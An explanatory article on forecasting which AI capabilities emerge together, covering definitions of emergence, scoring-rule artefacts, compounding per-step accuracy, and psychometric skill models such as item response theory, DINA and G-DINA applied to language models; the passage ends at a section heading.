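# Forecasting Which AI Capabilities Will Emerge Together

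## What it means for AI capabilities to emerge together

New AI models can often do several things that their predecessors could not. Forecasting co-emergence means predicting which abilities will arrive at about the same time, and how probable that is. The main reason to expect abilities to emerge together is that different problems can require the same underlying skill, so a model that gains the skill may become able to solve all of them. Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, has statistical models for this kind of dependence in human test-takers, and in principle they could be used for AI models too. These forecasts matter most in practice for AI safety, because some abilities are dangerous mainly in combination.

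A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers produce it in a training run, which adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its predictions improve. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that they save partway through the run. Testers measure what a model can do with a benchmark, a fixed collection of problems with a scoring rule. Each problem, marked right or wrong, is an item, and a set of similar items, such as three-digit additions, represents a task. A model has a capability when it succeeds reliably on a task, above a stated threshold. A skill is an ability that several tasks may need, such as carrying a digit. Researchers can't observe skills directly, so they infer them from patterns of success and failure.

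An ability can seem absent in one model and present in the next. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a well-known case from early models, in which accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 1% in a model with 6 billion parameters to 8% in one with 13 billion and 80% in one with 175 billion. Anyone who had tested only the smallest model would probably have concluded that it lacked the ability. Short tests make this mistake more likely, because a model with a true success rate of 1% will score zero on a fifty-item test about 60% of the time.

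Writers use the word "emergence" loosely. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, found it applied both to surprising jumps in accuracy and to any ability that developers had not explicitly trained for. For forecasting, it works better to define emergence as the first point, in training, scale or calendar time, at which performance on a task passes a stated threshold. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, date tasks this way, by the first checkpoint above a fixed accuracy. They also tried a relative threshold, a fraction of the model's own best score, but found that the order in which tasks emerge was consistent across models only with the fixed threshold. This isn't very surprising, because under a relative threshold a model that never gets beyond 10% on a task still counts as having acquired it at some point.

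The definition deliberately doesn't require a sudden change, but it makes the date of emergence depend on the threshold. In the addition example, a 5% threshold puts emergence at 13 billion parameters and a 50% threshold puts it at 175 billion. If two capabilities both improve gradually, someone can therefore make their emergence dates coincide or differ by choosing the thresholds after seeing the results.

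### Together across what?

Two or more capabilities co-emerge when they appear within a stated interval of each other more often than a stated baseline predicts. The interval must be measured along some axis, and there are at least three candidates, which discussions tend to conflate.

Two capabilities can emerge together in the sequence of released models, meaning that the same release, or releases a few months apart, first pass the threshold for each. This sense matters most to a government or company deciding what to test for. It is also the hardest to interpret, because successive releases differ in size, training data and later tuning at the same time. A developer that adds a lot of mathematics and a lot of code to the same training run may get two new capabilities in one release even if no skill links them.

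Another axis is model size within a family that shares a training recipe. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) mostly uses this axis when it describes performance on several tasks as jumping at around the same scale. But size doesn't determine the date a capability appears. The paper also lists 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while two larger models, with 137 billion and 175 billion, did not.

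The third is the series of checkpoints in one training run, where the recipe and the size stay constant and only the amount of training changes. This comes closest to observing a skill as it emerges, though the result depends partly on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared runs that differed in their random seed, the number that sets a model's starting state. The same capability appeared at quite different points in training, and in some small models it never appeared.

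Evidence that two capabilities emerge together on one axis, such as model size, doesn't necessarily show that they emerge together on another, such as training time. Both may be missing from a 7-billion-parameter model and present in a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family, yet appear far apart during the larger model's training. Co-mastery, the tendency of finished models that have one skill to also have another, doesn't show when either skill appeared.

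### What a usable forecast contains

A forecast that "reasoning and coding will improve together" is so vague that it can hardly turn out wrong. A testable forecast must name the capabilities, set a threshold for each, state the interval and what it is measured in, and give a probability. For example, it might give a 25% probability that the next model in a given family will be the first to pass 50% on both task A and task B.

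How bold a 25% forecast is depends on what a simpler method would have predicted, so the forecast needs a baseline. Suppose the next model has a 30% chance of passing the threshold on each of two tasks. If the two emerge independently, the chance that both do is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If a single general factor, one dimension of overall ability, instead determines performance on both without any noise, a model that passes the harder threshold also passes the easier one. The joint chance is then the smaller of the two separate chances, here 30%. So 25% is far above the first baseline and a little below the second. It is easy to predict better than the independence baseline if models simply improve at most things at once. A forecast based on specific shared skills is worth making only if it also predicts better than the general factor, by identifying which pairs will emerge together and which won't.

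A single hit proves little either way, because "more often than the baseline" is a claim about frequencies. Testing it requires many pairs of capabilities, many runs, or both.

Some forecasts have most of these parts. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) registered its predictions before scoring any answers. One was that restraint in giving advice would emerge at the step from a smaller to a mid-sized model, with a minimum effect size fixed in advance. That prediction failed in all four closed model families. A second prediction, about the handling of safety-related requests, also failed, as did a third that depended on the first two. Only a different behaviour, emotional calibration, emerged robustly, at steps that varied by family. If the researchers had looked for emergence only after scoring the answers, they could have reported that result as a success.

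### Are the jumps real?

Much of the debate about emergence has been about how suddenly abilities appear. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero on arithmetic problems across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. Performance on unscrambling words, transliterating phonetic script and answering questions in Persian also rose sharply at similar scales.

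Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, answered that the scoring rule produces most of this. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and the answer is *L* tokens long. If only an exact match counts, and errors are independent, the score is *p* to the power *L*. A smooth rise in *p* then looks like a long flat stretch followed by a leap. They rescored the same GPT-3 arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, and the leap became a slope. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had labelled by hand in BIG-Bench, a suite of over 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and all-or-nothing multiple choice. (How telling that is depends on how many of the tasks use those rules in the first place.)

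Wei and colleagues had themselves found that, on six tasks, the probability small models gave to correct answers rose while their accuracy stayed at chance. But on three tasks where they tried giving partial credit, scores still jumped.

Berti and colleagues raise a different objection, to the replacement score. If the right sum is 9724 and a model answers 2724, counting wrong tokens shows only a small error, although the answer is off by 7,000. This objection seems right. A smooth curve under partial credit may be the better guide to when a capability will arrive, but someone relying on the sum needs every digit to be right. Many dangerous tasks are similar, because completing only most of a procedure may be useless. An all-or-nothing score can therefore measure what people care about even when it distorts what is changing inside a model.

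Later work has made it hard to argue that emergence is purely an artefact of how capabilities are measured, though that explanation still holds for some of the evidence. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks with continuous measures, such as the probability given to the right option, and still found a turning point once the model's loss (its average prediction error) had fallen below a certain level. Baherwani and colleagues found that the probability of the correct token itself rises sharply within a short stretch of training, although their models all had fewer than a billion parameters and their tasks were elementary.

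In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models, varying only the random seed within each size. At many sizes, the results split into two clusters, successes and failures, with few in between. The probability of landing in the successful cluster rises gradually with size, so a researcher who trains one model per size may see either a sudden jump or gradual improvement, depending on the seed. The split persisted under continuous scores. It also appeared when they partly reset a pretrained model 80 times and retrained it on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In that experiment, one cluster scored near 0% because those models had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. A model that acquires this shared skill could rise above zero in law, history and physics together,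 even though the skill is not knowledge of any of those subjects.

According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analyzed two leaderboard snapshots of released models, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569, and found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks. Single runs could still contain abrupt jumps, because the average of thousands of models climbs smoothly if they jump at different places. Similarly, in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) found that a single run can contain frequent breakthroughs on particular groups of examples that hardly show in the overall loss curve.

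As of November 2026, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not others, and there is no general way yet to tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanisms. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a thresholded score can jump even when the underlying quantity changes in arbitrarily small steps. Two simultaneous jumps are therefore not enough on their own to count as evidence of a shared skill.

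### Two long tasks with nothing in common

The coincidence arises easily. For example, a task might have ten steps, all of which must be right. If the model has the same probability of getting each step right, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake, its chance of succeeding is that probability to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
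| 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

Two capabilities can emerge together even if they share no skills. Suppose one task is a chain of ten chemical calculations and the other is planning a ten-leg rail journey. If broad improvement between one model and the next raises accuracy per step from 80% to 95% on both tasks, and each step succeeds independently, the chance of getting all ten steps right rises by 49 points, from about 11% to 60%. With a threshold of 50%, both capabilities are absent in the older model and present in the newer one, although the tasks have only their length and the general improvement in common.

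Tasks of very different lengths also become feasible within a narrow band of per-step accuracy. To reach a 50% success rate, a ten-step task needs 93.3% accuracy per step, a twenty-step task 96.6% and a thirty-step task 97.7%. The width of this band doesn't determine how long a model family takes to cross it.

The formula can overestimate performance on long tasks because it assumes that accuracy is constant and steps are independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula as an illustration and tests it by having models keep a running sum over many turns. The best model that answered without reasoning first was nearly perfect on the first step but fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% per step, it would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns. Accuracy per step dropped as the task went on, partly because models made more errors after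 seeing their own earlier ones, though models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. *h1* (2025) found a similar shortfall on chains of school mathematics problems. Its model solved about 83% of single problems, which would give 47% on chains of four if the steps were independent. It actually solved 6.7% of those chains, and training on chains of three raised this to 15.6%.

These results complicate the example, because the chemistry and rail journey tasks may share a skill after all if long tasks require an ability to stay on course as well as accuracy on each step. A list of the tasks' subject matter would miss that skill. Scoring the steps separately helps show whether it exists. If step accuracy rises smoothly on both tasks, and its tenth power reproduces the jumps in whole-task success, a shared skill isn't needed to explain the jumps. If whole-task success rises by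 more than step accuracy accounts for, and does so on both tasks at once, a shared skill becomes a serious candidate.

### Gaps between measurements

Widely spaced measurements can also make abilities seem to emerge together. DeepMind's Gopher family, one of the model families Wei and colleagues used, jumps from 7.1 billion parameters to 280 billion, with over forty times the training compute. Any two abilities that emerge between those sizes are recorded as emerging at the same scale. PaLM came in only three sizes, and more than forty BIG-Bench tasks are listed as first emerging with it, including physics questions, English proverbs and automatic debugging.

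Chance alone accounts for much of the apparent joint emergence. If capabilities emerge independently and a model family has only three sizes at which they can first appear, any two will first appear at the same size at least a third of the time. With twenty checkpoints, the minimum falls to 5%, though the actual rate is higher if emergence is concentrated in one part of the range. Closer spacing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Baherwani and colleagues used 154 checkpoints per run, most of them 1,000 training steps apart, and dated emergence to the midpoint between the last failure and the first success, so two capabilities that emerged 900 steps apart could still receive the same date. The interval in a forecast can't usefully be shorter than the gap between measurements, and the independence baseline has to use the same gaps as the data.

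## How a skill model turns shared skills into a forecast

Forecasting whether two tasks will emerge together requires knowing how skills combine as well as which skills the tasks share. An AI model with two of the three skills a task needs might fail every item, solve some of them, or do nearly as well as a model with all three. Psychometricians have statistical models for each case, and these models give different forecasts from the same skill table.

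Most of these models describe test-takers at a single moment, so a forecast needs a further assumption about how AI models gain skills over time. The simplest is that an AI model gains skills one at a time and doesn't lose them.

### One ability

Item response theory goes back to work by Rasch and by Lord. Sijtsma and Junker credit a 1968 book by Lord and Novick with setting it beside the older practice of analysing total scores. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is

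$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $X_{ij}$ is 1 if AI model $i$ gets item $j$ right and 0 if it doesn't. The AI model's ability is $\theta_i$, the item's difficulty is $b_j$, and $a_j$ sets how steeply success rises with ability. Rasch's version fixes every $a_j$ at 1. An AI model whose ability equals an item's difficulty then has a 50% chance of solving it, and one with an ability one unit higher has a 73% chance. For multiple-choice items, where guessing helps, another parameter can raise the minimum chance of success above zero (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, 2025).

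A skill model with only one ability is another form of the general-factor baseline, because the timing of two tasks depends only on their difficulties. If ability grows by one unit a year, a task of difficulty 1.0 reaches 50% about ten weeks before a task of difficulty 1.2, whether both are algebra problems or one is algebra and the other is translation.

### Several abilities

According to *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026), Sympson (1978) and Reckase (1985) were among those who extended the theory to several abilities. The extension comes in two forms. In a compensatory model, strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another:

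$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_{jk}\theta_{ik}-d_j\Big)$$

The ability of AI model $i$ on skill $k$ is $\theta_{ik}$, $K$ is the number of skills, $a_{jk}$ is the weight of skill $k$ on item $j$, and $d_j$ is the item's overall difficulty. In a noncompensatory model, the AI model has to succeed on each component, so the probabilities multiply:

$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\sigma(\theta_{ik}-b_{jk})$$

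where $b_{jk}$ is how much of skill $k$ the item demands. Take an item with two skills, weights of 1 and difficulties of 0. Under the compensatory formula, an AI model with abilities 0 and 0 has the same 50% chance as one with abilities 2 and −2, because only the sum counts. Under the product formula the balanced model has a 25% chance and the lopsided one about 10%. Its weaker skill caps its success at 12%, however far the stronger one improves.

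Some evidence suggests that the product form fits language models better. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of language models on 1,040 planning problems and compared how well the two forms predicted held-out answers. The average log-loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what happened, was 0.357 with one ability, 0.353 with two compensatory abilities and 0.325 with two abilities in a product. Larger models and longer reasoning raised one of the two abilities but hardly changed the other, so the product formula still gave some tasks a low chance of success.

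The compensatory formula in this comparison gives both abilities the same weight on every item, so its predictions depend only on their sum, which is equivalent to a single ability. It would have been surprising if it had done much better than the one-ability model. The result supports the product formula over a single dimension, but a compensatory model with different weights for different items could still do as well as the product formula.

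Choosing the wrong form can bias skill estimates. *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* cites a simulation in which Buchholz and Hartig (2018) generated answers from a noncompensatory model, fitted a compensatory one to them, and found that it significantly underestimated skills. Researchers have still tended to avoid the noncompensatory form because its parameters are harder to estimate.

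A skill model's description also may not match its formula. *From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) diagnosed 30 language models on accounting questions and described a correct answer as a sign that the model has all the skills the question requires. But its formula multiplies each skill level by the question's demand for that skill and adds up the results. This makes it compensatory, meaning that a high level of one required skill can offset a low level of another. None of these quantities can be negative, so the formula as written never gives a success probability below 50%. Using the skill profiles to date a capability's emergence by the last required skill to arrive would therefore apply a rule that isn't in the fitted model.

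### When every listed skill is necessary

Cognitive diagnosis models usually replace graded abilities with yes-or-no mastery. The strictest of the common ones is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". Junker and Sijtsma (2001), in *Cognitive Assessment Models With Few Assumptions*, gave it its standard formulation and traced the idea to Haertel and, before that, to Macready and Dayton in 1977. It has two steps. The first checks whether AI model $i$ has every skill that item $j$ lists:

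$$\xi_{ij}=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{ik}^{\,q_{jk}}$$

Here $\alpha_{ik}$ is 1 if the AI model has skill $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $q_{jk}$ is the entry in the skill table, 1 if the item needs the skill and 0 otherwise. A skill that the item doesn't need contributes a factor of 1 and drops out. So $\xi_{ij}$ is 1 if no required skill is missing and 0 if even one is. The second step adds noise:

$$P(X_{ij}=1)=(1-s_j)^{\xi_{ij}}\,g_j^{\,1-\xi_{ij}}$$

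The slip parameter $s_j$ is the chance that an AI model fails item $j$ despite having all the skills it needs, and the guess parameter $g_j$ is the chance that it succeeds while lacking at least one of them. Suppose an item needs three skills, with a guess rate of 5% and a slip rate of 10%. A model with two or fewer of the skills succeeds 5% of the time, and a model with all three succeeds 90% of the time.

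DINA is attractive for forecasting emergence because it produces this flat stretch followed by a jump. *A statistical framework for dynamic cognitive diagnosis in digital learning environments* (2025) makes the small change needed to date the jump. It adds a time index, so that a student may lack skill $k$ at one time and have it later. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, fitted the version without a time index to the answers of 2,765 language models on 903 hard mathematics problems. They chose DINA because multi-step problems often need several skills jointly. With 28 skills there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, possible combinations of mastery, so they had to estimate each model's profile directly instead of summing over every combination.

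Junker and Sijtsma warn that actual slipping and guessing may be the least important reasons for a mismatch between skills and answers, so the names "slip" and "guess" can mislead. A badly worded item, a wrong entry in the skill table or an alternative way of solving the problem would also affect the estimated slip and guess rates. Their own example suggests that a sensible-looking skill table can be nearly useless for prediction. They fitted DINA to the answers of 417 schoolchildren on nine reasoning tasks, such as working out that stick A is shorter than stick C after seeing A beside B and B beside C. Their skill table listed three kinds of object comparison and three levels of memory load. On the seven tasks that at least one child solved, the estimated guess rates ran from 36% to 66% and the slip rates were close to 50%. On two tasks, children who supposedly lacked a skill were estimated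 to do better than those who had them all. A Rasch model with a single ability fitted six of the tasks well.

Junker and Sijtsma's NIDA model, a close relative of DINA, puts the noise in the skills instead of the item. Each required skill has its own slip rate $s_k$ and guess rate $g_k$, and the success probability is the product of $1-s_k$ for the skills the AI model has and $g_k$ for those it lacks. If an item requires three skills, each with a 5% slip rate and a 30% guess rate, the success probability is 3% with no skills, 9% with one, 27% with two and 86% with all three. A 50% threshold still puts emergence at the last skill, but the earlier skills now visibly raise the success rate, which a forecaster could use as a warning.

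### When one skill is enough, and everything between

Some tasks have more than one route to success. An AI model might multiply two large numbers either by long multiplication or by writing and running a short program. DINO, with "or" in place of "and", covers this case. Templin and Henson, in *Measurement of psychological disorders using cognitive diagnosis models*, introduced it in 2006 and applied it to pathological gambling. The check becomes

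$$\omega_{ij}=1-\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-\alpha_{ik})^{q_{jk}}$$

which is 1 as soon as the AI model has any one listed skill. The slip and guess formula stays the same, with $\omega_{ij}$ in place of $\xi_{ij}$. Under DINO a task emerges with the first of its skills, and later ones change nothing.

De la Torre (2011), in *The Generalized DINA Model Framework*, showed that several such models are special cases of a more general one, G-DINA. For an item that needs two skills it is

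$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\delta_{j0}+\delta_{j1}\alpha_{i1}+\delta_{j2}\alpha_{i2}+\delta_{j12}\,\alpha_{i1}\alpha_{i2}$$

The first term, $\delta_{j0}$, is the success rate with neither skill. The next two are what each skill adds by itself, and $\delta_{j12}$ is what having both adds beyond their separate effects. With more skills, the formula has a term for every pair, every triple and so on, up to the full set. Setting every term except the first and last to zero gives DINA. The table shows three invented items that have the same success rates with neither skill and with both.

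| Skills the AI model has | DINA | DINO | Additive (no pair term) |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| only skill 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| only skill 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Which skills the additive item needs depends partly on the threshold chosen for emergence. At a threshold of 30%, the item emerges when the first of the two skills arrives, as under DINO. At 70%, it emerges only once both have arrived, as under DINA. At 50%, it emerges when skill 2 arrives, whether or not skill 1 has.

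G-DINA is more general than DINA but has more parameters to estimate. For an item that requires three skills, G-DINA has eight parameters and DINA has two. With five skills, G-DINA has 32 and DINA still has two. De la Torre's framework includes a statistical test of whether a simpler model is adequate for each item. Von Davier's general diagnostic model is broader still and covers both DINA and item response theory, according to *A Survey of Models for Cognitive Diagnosis* (2024).

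Neural versions learn the combination rule from data. In NeuralCDM, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cognitive Diagnosis for Intelligent Education Systems*, proposed for school exercises, every student has a proficiency between 0 and 1 on each skill. The first step computes

$$x_{ijk}=q_{jk}\,(h_{ik}-d_{jk})\,c_j$$

where $h_{ik}$ is the proficiency, $d_{jk}$ the difficulty of skill $k$ on the item, and $c_j$ how sharply the item separates strong students from weak ones. Multiplying by $q_{jk}$ removes every skill the item doesn't need. A small neural network then turns these numbers into a probability. Wang and colleagues allow the network only positive weights, so greater proficiency in a required skill can never lower the predicted chance of success.

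The model implies little about timing beyond that restriction. Positive weights can approximate an "and", an "or" or a weighted sum, so whether two tasks should jump together depends on what the network has learned. To find out, a forecaster would have to raise one proficiency at a time in the fitted model and see which predictions cross the threshold.

### Prerequisites

None of these formulas limits the order in which skills can arrive. Knowledge space theory, which Doignon and Falmagne introduced in 1985, models the order in which people can master tasks, without assuming hidden skills. Their later overview, *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (2015), defines a knowledge state as the set of problem types someone has mastered, and a knowledge structure as the collection of states that can occur. A learning space is a knowledge structure in which a learner can get from any state to any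 larger state that contains it by mastering one problem type at a time, and in which knowing more never prevents someone from learning something new.

One of Doignon and Falmagne's examples has ten problem types from beginning algebra. Ten types could form 1,024 different sets, but only 34 of them are states. A student who can plot points, graph integer functions, add integers, multiply decimals by whole numbers and find equivalent fractions is ready to learn only three of the other five: multiplying two binomials, simplifying quotients with exponents, and graphing a line from its equation. Doignon and Falmagne call these three types the outer fringe of the student's state. From hundreds of thousands of assessments in ALEKS, a teaching system based on the theory, they estimate that students succeed in learning a problem type from their outer fringe about 93% of the time. Whether AI models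 also learn prerequisites first would have to be tested separately.

Tasks in a learning space arrive one at a time, so strictly none emerge together, but the wider theory can represent joint arrival. In another of their examples, with four tasks *a* to *d*, the possible states are the empty set, {*c*}, {*d*}, {*c*, *d*}, {*a*, *b*, *c*}, {*a*, *b*, *d*} and the full set. No state contains *a* or *b* without the other, so a learner has to gain the two together. Under DINA, two tasks that require the same skills would produce this pattern. This suggests looking in benchmark data for pairs of tasks where every AI model can do both or neither. After allowing for noise, a single model that reliably does one task but not the other would count against the pattern.

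In 1988 Falmagne and Doignon published a version that allows for errors, the basic local independence model (BLIM). Researchers have disputed its exact relation to DINA. *The BLIM, the DINA, and Their Polytomous Extensions* argues that one BLIM can correspond to a class of cognitive diagnosis models. If that is right, different skill tables can imply the same possible states, so data on which tasks go together can't always distinguish between them.

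### The skill that arrives last

Under DINA, co-emergence comes down to a question about two lists. Let $S_A$ be the list of skills that task A needs and $t_k$ the time at which an AI model gains skill $k$. Suppose that the task's guess rate is below the emergence threshold and its success rate with all the skills is above it. The task then emerges at

$$T_A=\max_{k\in S_A} t_k$$

which is the arrival of its last-acquired skill. Now take a second task, B, and look at the skill that arrives last among all those on either list. If both tasks need it, both emerge at that moment. If only A needs it, B already has everything it requires and has emerged earlier. So, when no two skills arrive at exactly the same moment, A and B emerge together if and only if they have the same last-acquired skill. Sharing other skills doesn't help.

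If nothing is known about the order, the simplest assumption is that every order is equally likely. Each skill on the combined list then has the same chance of being last, and

$$P(T_A=T_B)=\frac{|S_A\cap S_B|}{|S_A\cup S_B|}$$

In the skill model, the chance that two tasks emerge together is the number of skills they share divided by the number of skills that at least one of them needs. Suppose task A needs skills {1, 2, 3}, task B needs {2, 3, 4} and task C needs {1, 5}. A and B share two skills out of four, so their chance is 1/2. A and C share one out of four, so their chance is 1/4. B and C share none, so their chance is 0.

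These fractions describe ignorance of the order. Once the order is known, the answer for each pair is simply yes or no.

| Order in which skills arrive | A emerges with | B emerges with | C emerges with | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | skill 3 | skill 4 | skill 5 | none |
| 1, 4, 5, 2, 3 | skill 3 | skill 3 | skill 5 | A and B |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | skill 1 | skill 4 | skill 1 | A and C |

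In the top row, A and B emerge separately although they share half their skills. In the bottom row, A and C emerge together although they have less in common than A and B.

Partial knowledge of the order falls between these cases. In every case, the probability that two tasks emerge together is the sum of each shared skill's probability of arriving last on the combined list. If skill 3, which both tasks need, is much harder than the other three and has a 70% chance of arriving last, A and B have at least a 70% chance of emerging together. Identifying the hardest skill may therefore help a forecaster more than counting the shared skills accurately.

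Prerequisites can raise or lower the chance that A and B emerge together. If skill 3 can't arrive before skill 1, and the remaining orders are equally likely, the chance rises from 1/2 to 3/4, because skill 1 can no longer be last. If instead skill 4 can't arrive before skill 3, the chance falls to 1/4.

The skills an AI model already has matter even more, because they drop off both lists. A model with skills 2 and 3 lacks only skill 1 for task A and only skill 4 for task B, so the two tasks can no longer emerge together. A model with skills 1 and 4 lacks the same two skills for both tasks, so they are certain to emerge together. Under DINA, both models score at the guess rate on A and B, so a forecaster needs easier items that isolate the skills to tell them apart. Junker and Sijtsma make a related point about estimation, which is that an answer gives information about one skill only when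 the test-taker already has all the others the task needs.

Under the equal-orders assumption, the formula's result depends on how finely someone chose to divide the skills, a weakness that better data may not fix. Suppose an analyst splits skill 2 into two finer skills, 2a and 2b, and lists both wherever skill 2 appeared. The sets of tasks that an AI model could have mastered are the same as before, but A and B now share three skills out of five, so the formula gives 3/5 instead of 1/2. The fraction is therefore best treated as a starting point until there is evidence about the order.

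Three tasks emerge together only if the last of their combined skills to arrive is one that all three need. A, B and C have no skill in common, so the chance is 0. The chance that two of them emerge together is still 3/4, the sum of 1/2 for A and B and 1/4 for A and C, which can't both happen. If a task D that needs {3, 5} replaces C, all three tasks need skill 3. That is one of the five skills in the combined list, so the chance that all three emerge together is 1/5. Multiplying the chance for A and B (1/2) by the chance for B and D (1/4) would give 1/8, which is too low because both coincidences become more likely when skill 3 arrives late.

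Under DINO, two "or" tasks emerge together when the first skill to arrive from their combined list is one they share. The fractions are the same as under DINA because every skill is as likely to arrive first as last. The models can still give different forecasts for a particular order. If the skills arrive as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, A and C emerge together with skill 1 under DINO, while all three tasks emerge separately under DINA.

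All this concerns emergence at the same instant, and forecasts usually concern the same release. Suppose each skill is equally likely to arrive in any of several releases, independently of the others. The chance that two tasks first appear in the same release is then:

| Tasks | Same instant | Ten releases | Three releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (two shared skills) | 50% | 60% | 78% |
| A and C (one shared skill) | 25% | 36% | 60% |
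| B and C (none) | 0% | 15% | 48% |

With only three releases, tasks that share no skills coincide almost half the time. The fair comparison for A and B is a pair of three-skill tasks with no overlap, which would coincide in 56% of cases with three releases and 18% with ten. Sharing skills adds about 21 percentage points with three releases and 42 with ten, so the forecast is easier to test when releases are close together.

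### Shared jumps or correlated growth

In a compensatory model, success on a task doesn't depend on acquiring one last missing skill. A gain in a skill raises the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same amount on every task that gives the skill the same weight, whatever the AI model's other abilities are. For example, if an AI model succeeds on 20% of one task and 60% of another, and a skill that both use with a weight of 1 improves by one unit, its scores rise to about 40% and 80%. Neither score crosses 50%. If abilities grow gradually, a compensatory model predicts correlated growth without a shared jump, and two tasks reach a threshold at the same time only if their difficulties happen to match.

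A jump alone isn't enough to tell which kind of model is right, though. A compensatory model also predicts a sudden rise on both tasks if a shared ability suddenly improves. And the product formula predicts smooth curves if the underlying abilities rise smoothly, even though it requires every skill. DINA predicts jumps because it both requires every skill and treats each one as either mastered or not.

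DINA and compensatory models differ most clearly in what they predict when an AI model gains one skill but lacks another. Suppose researchers train two AI models on skill 3 until both have it. The first already has skills 1 and 2, and the second has only skill 1. Under DINA, the first becomes able to do task A, while the second's performance on it doesn't change. Under a compensatory model with gradual abilities, the log-odds of success on task A rise by the same amount for both if skill 3 improved equally. In G-DINA's terms, the experiment measures how much the skills add jointly beyond what they add separately.

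Researchers can run a weaker version of this test on existing AI models. They would look for models that are very strong on one required skill and clearly lack another, judging each skill by items that need only that skill. If these models still succeed well above the guess rate on tasks listed as needing both skills, either the "and" assumption or the skill table is wrong.

Closely spaced checkpoints offer a further test of DINA. When an AI gains a skill, DINA predicts that its success rate will jump on every task for which that was the only missing skill, and stay the same on tasks that don't need the skill or that also need another skill the AI lacks. A compensatory model predicts some improvement on every task that uses the skill, though it can be too small to see. One unit of extra ability raises a success rate of 0.1% to only about 0.3%, so distinguishing slow growth from none requires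 a very long test or a continuous score.

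## Deciding which skills each task needs

A skill model takes its skill table as given, so a forecast of co-emergence can't be better than the table behind it. Changing a single entry can change the forecast from "certain to emerge together" to "certain to emerge apart". Experts can write the table, a language model can label the items, algorithms can group similar items and correct the groups with response data, or raters can score every item on fixed scales of cognitive demand. These methods tend to produce different errors, which affect a forecast in different ways.

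### What a wrong entry does to a forecast

Suppose task A needs skills 1 and 2, and task B needs skills 2 and 3. DINA treats every listed skill as necessary. If the skills are equally likely to arrive in any order, the chance that A and B emerge together is 1/3. A forecaster with a faulty skill table would calculate a different chance, but the true chance would still be 1/3.

| Error in the skill table | Skills listed for A | Skills listed for B | Forecast chance |
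|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| shared skill 2 missing from B | 1, 2 | 3 | 0 |
| unshared skill 1 missing from A | 2 | 2, 3 | 1/2 |
| spurious skill 4 on both | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 |
| spurious skill 4 on A only | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3 | 1/4 |
| skills 1 and 3 merged into M | M, 2 | 2, M | 1 |
| skill 2 split into 2a and 2b | 1, 2a | 2b, 3 | 0 |

A forecaster who overlooks a skill that two tasks share will underestimate the chance that the tasks emerge together. If only one of the tasks needs the overlooked skill, the tasks will look more alike than they are, and the forecaster will overestimate that chance.

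A spurious skill does the most harm when it is listed for many tasks and models acquire it late. The forecaster then expects all those tasks to emerge together once models have the skill, but they may emerge earlier and at different times. If the tasks are dangerous, forecasting them too late is worse than forecasting them too early.

Merging two skills into one makes tasks that need different skills appear to need the same one. In the example, merging gives tasks A and B identical skill lists, so the model assigns 100% probability to an outcome that happens a third of the time.

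### Experts and language models as labellers

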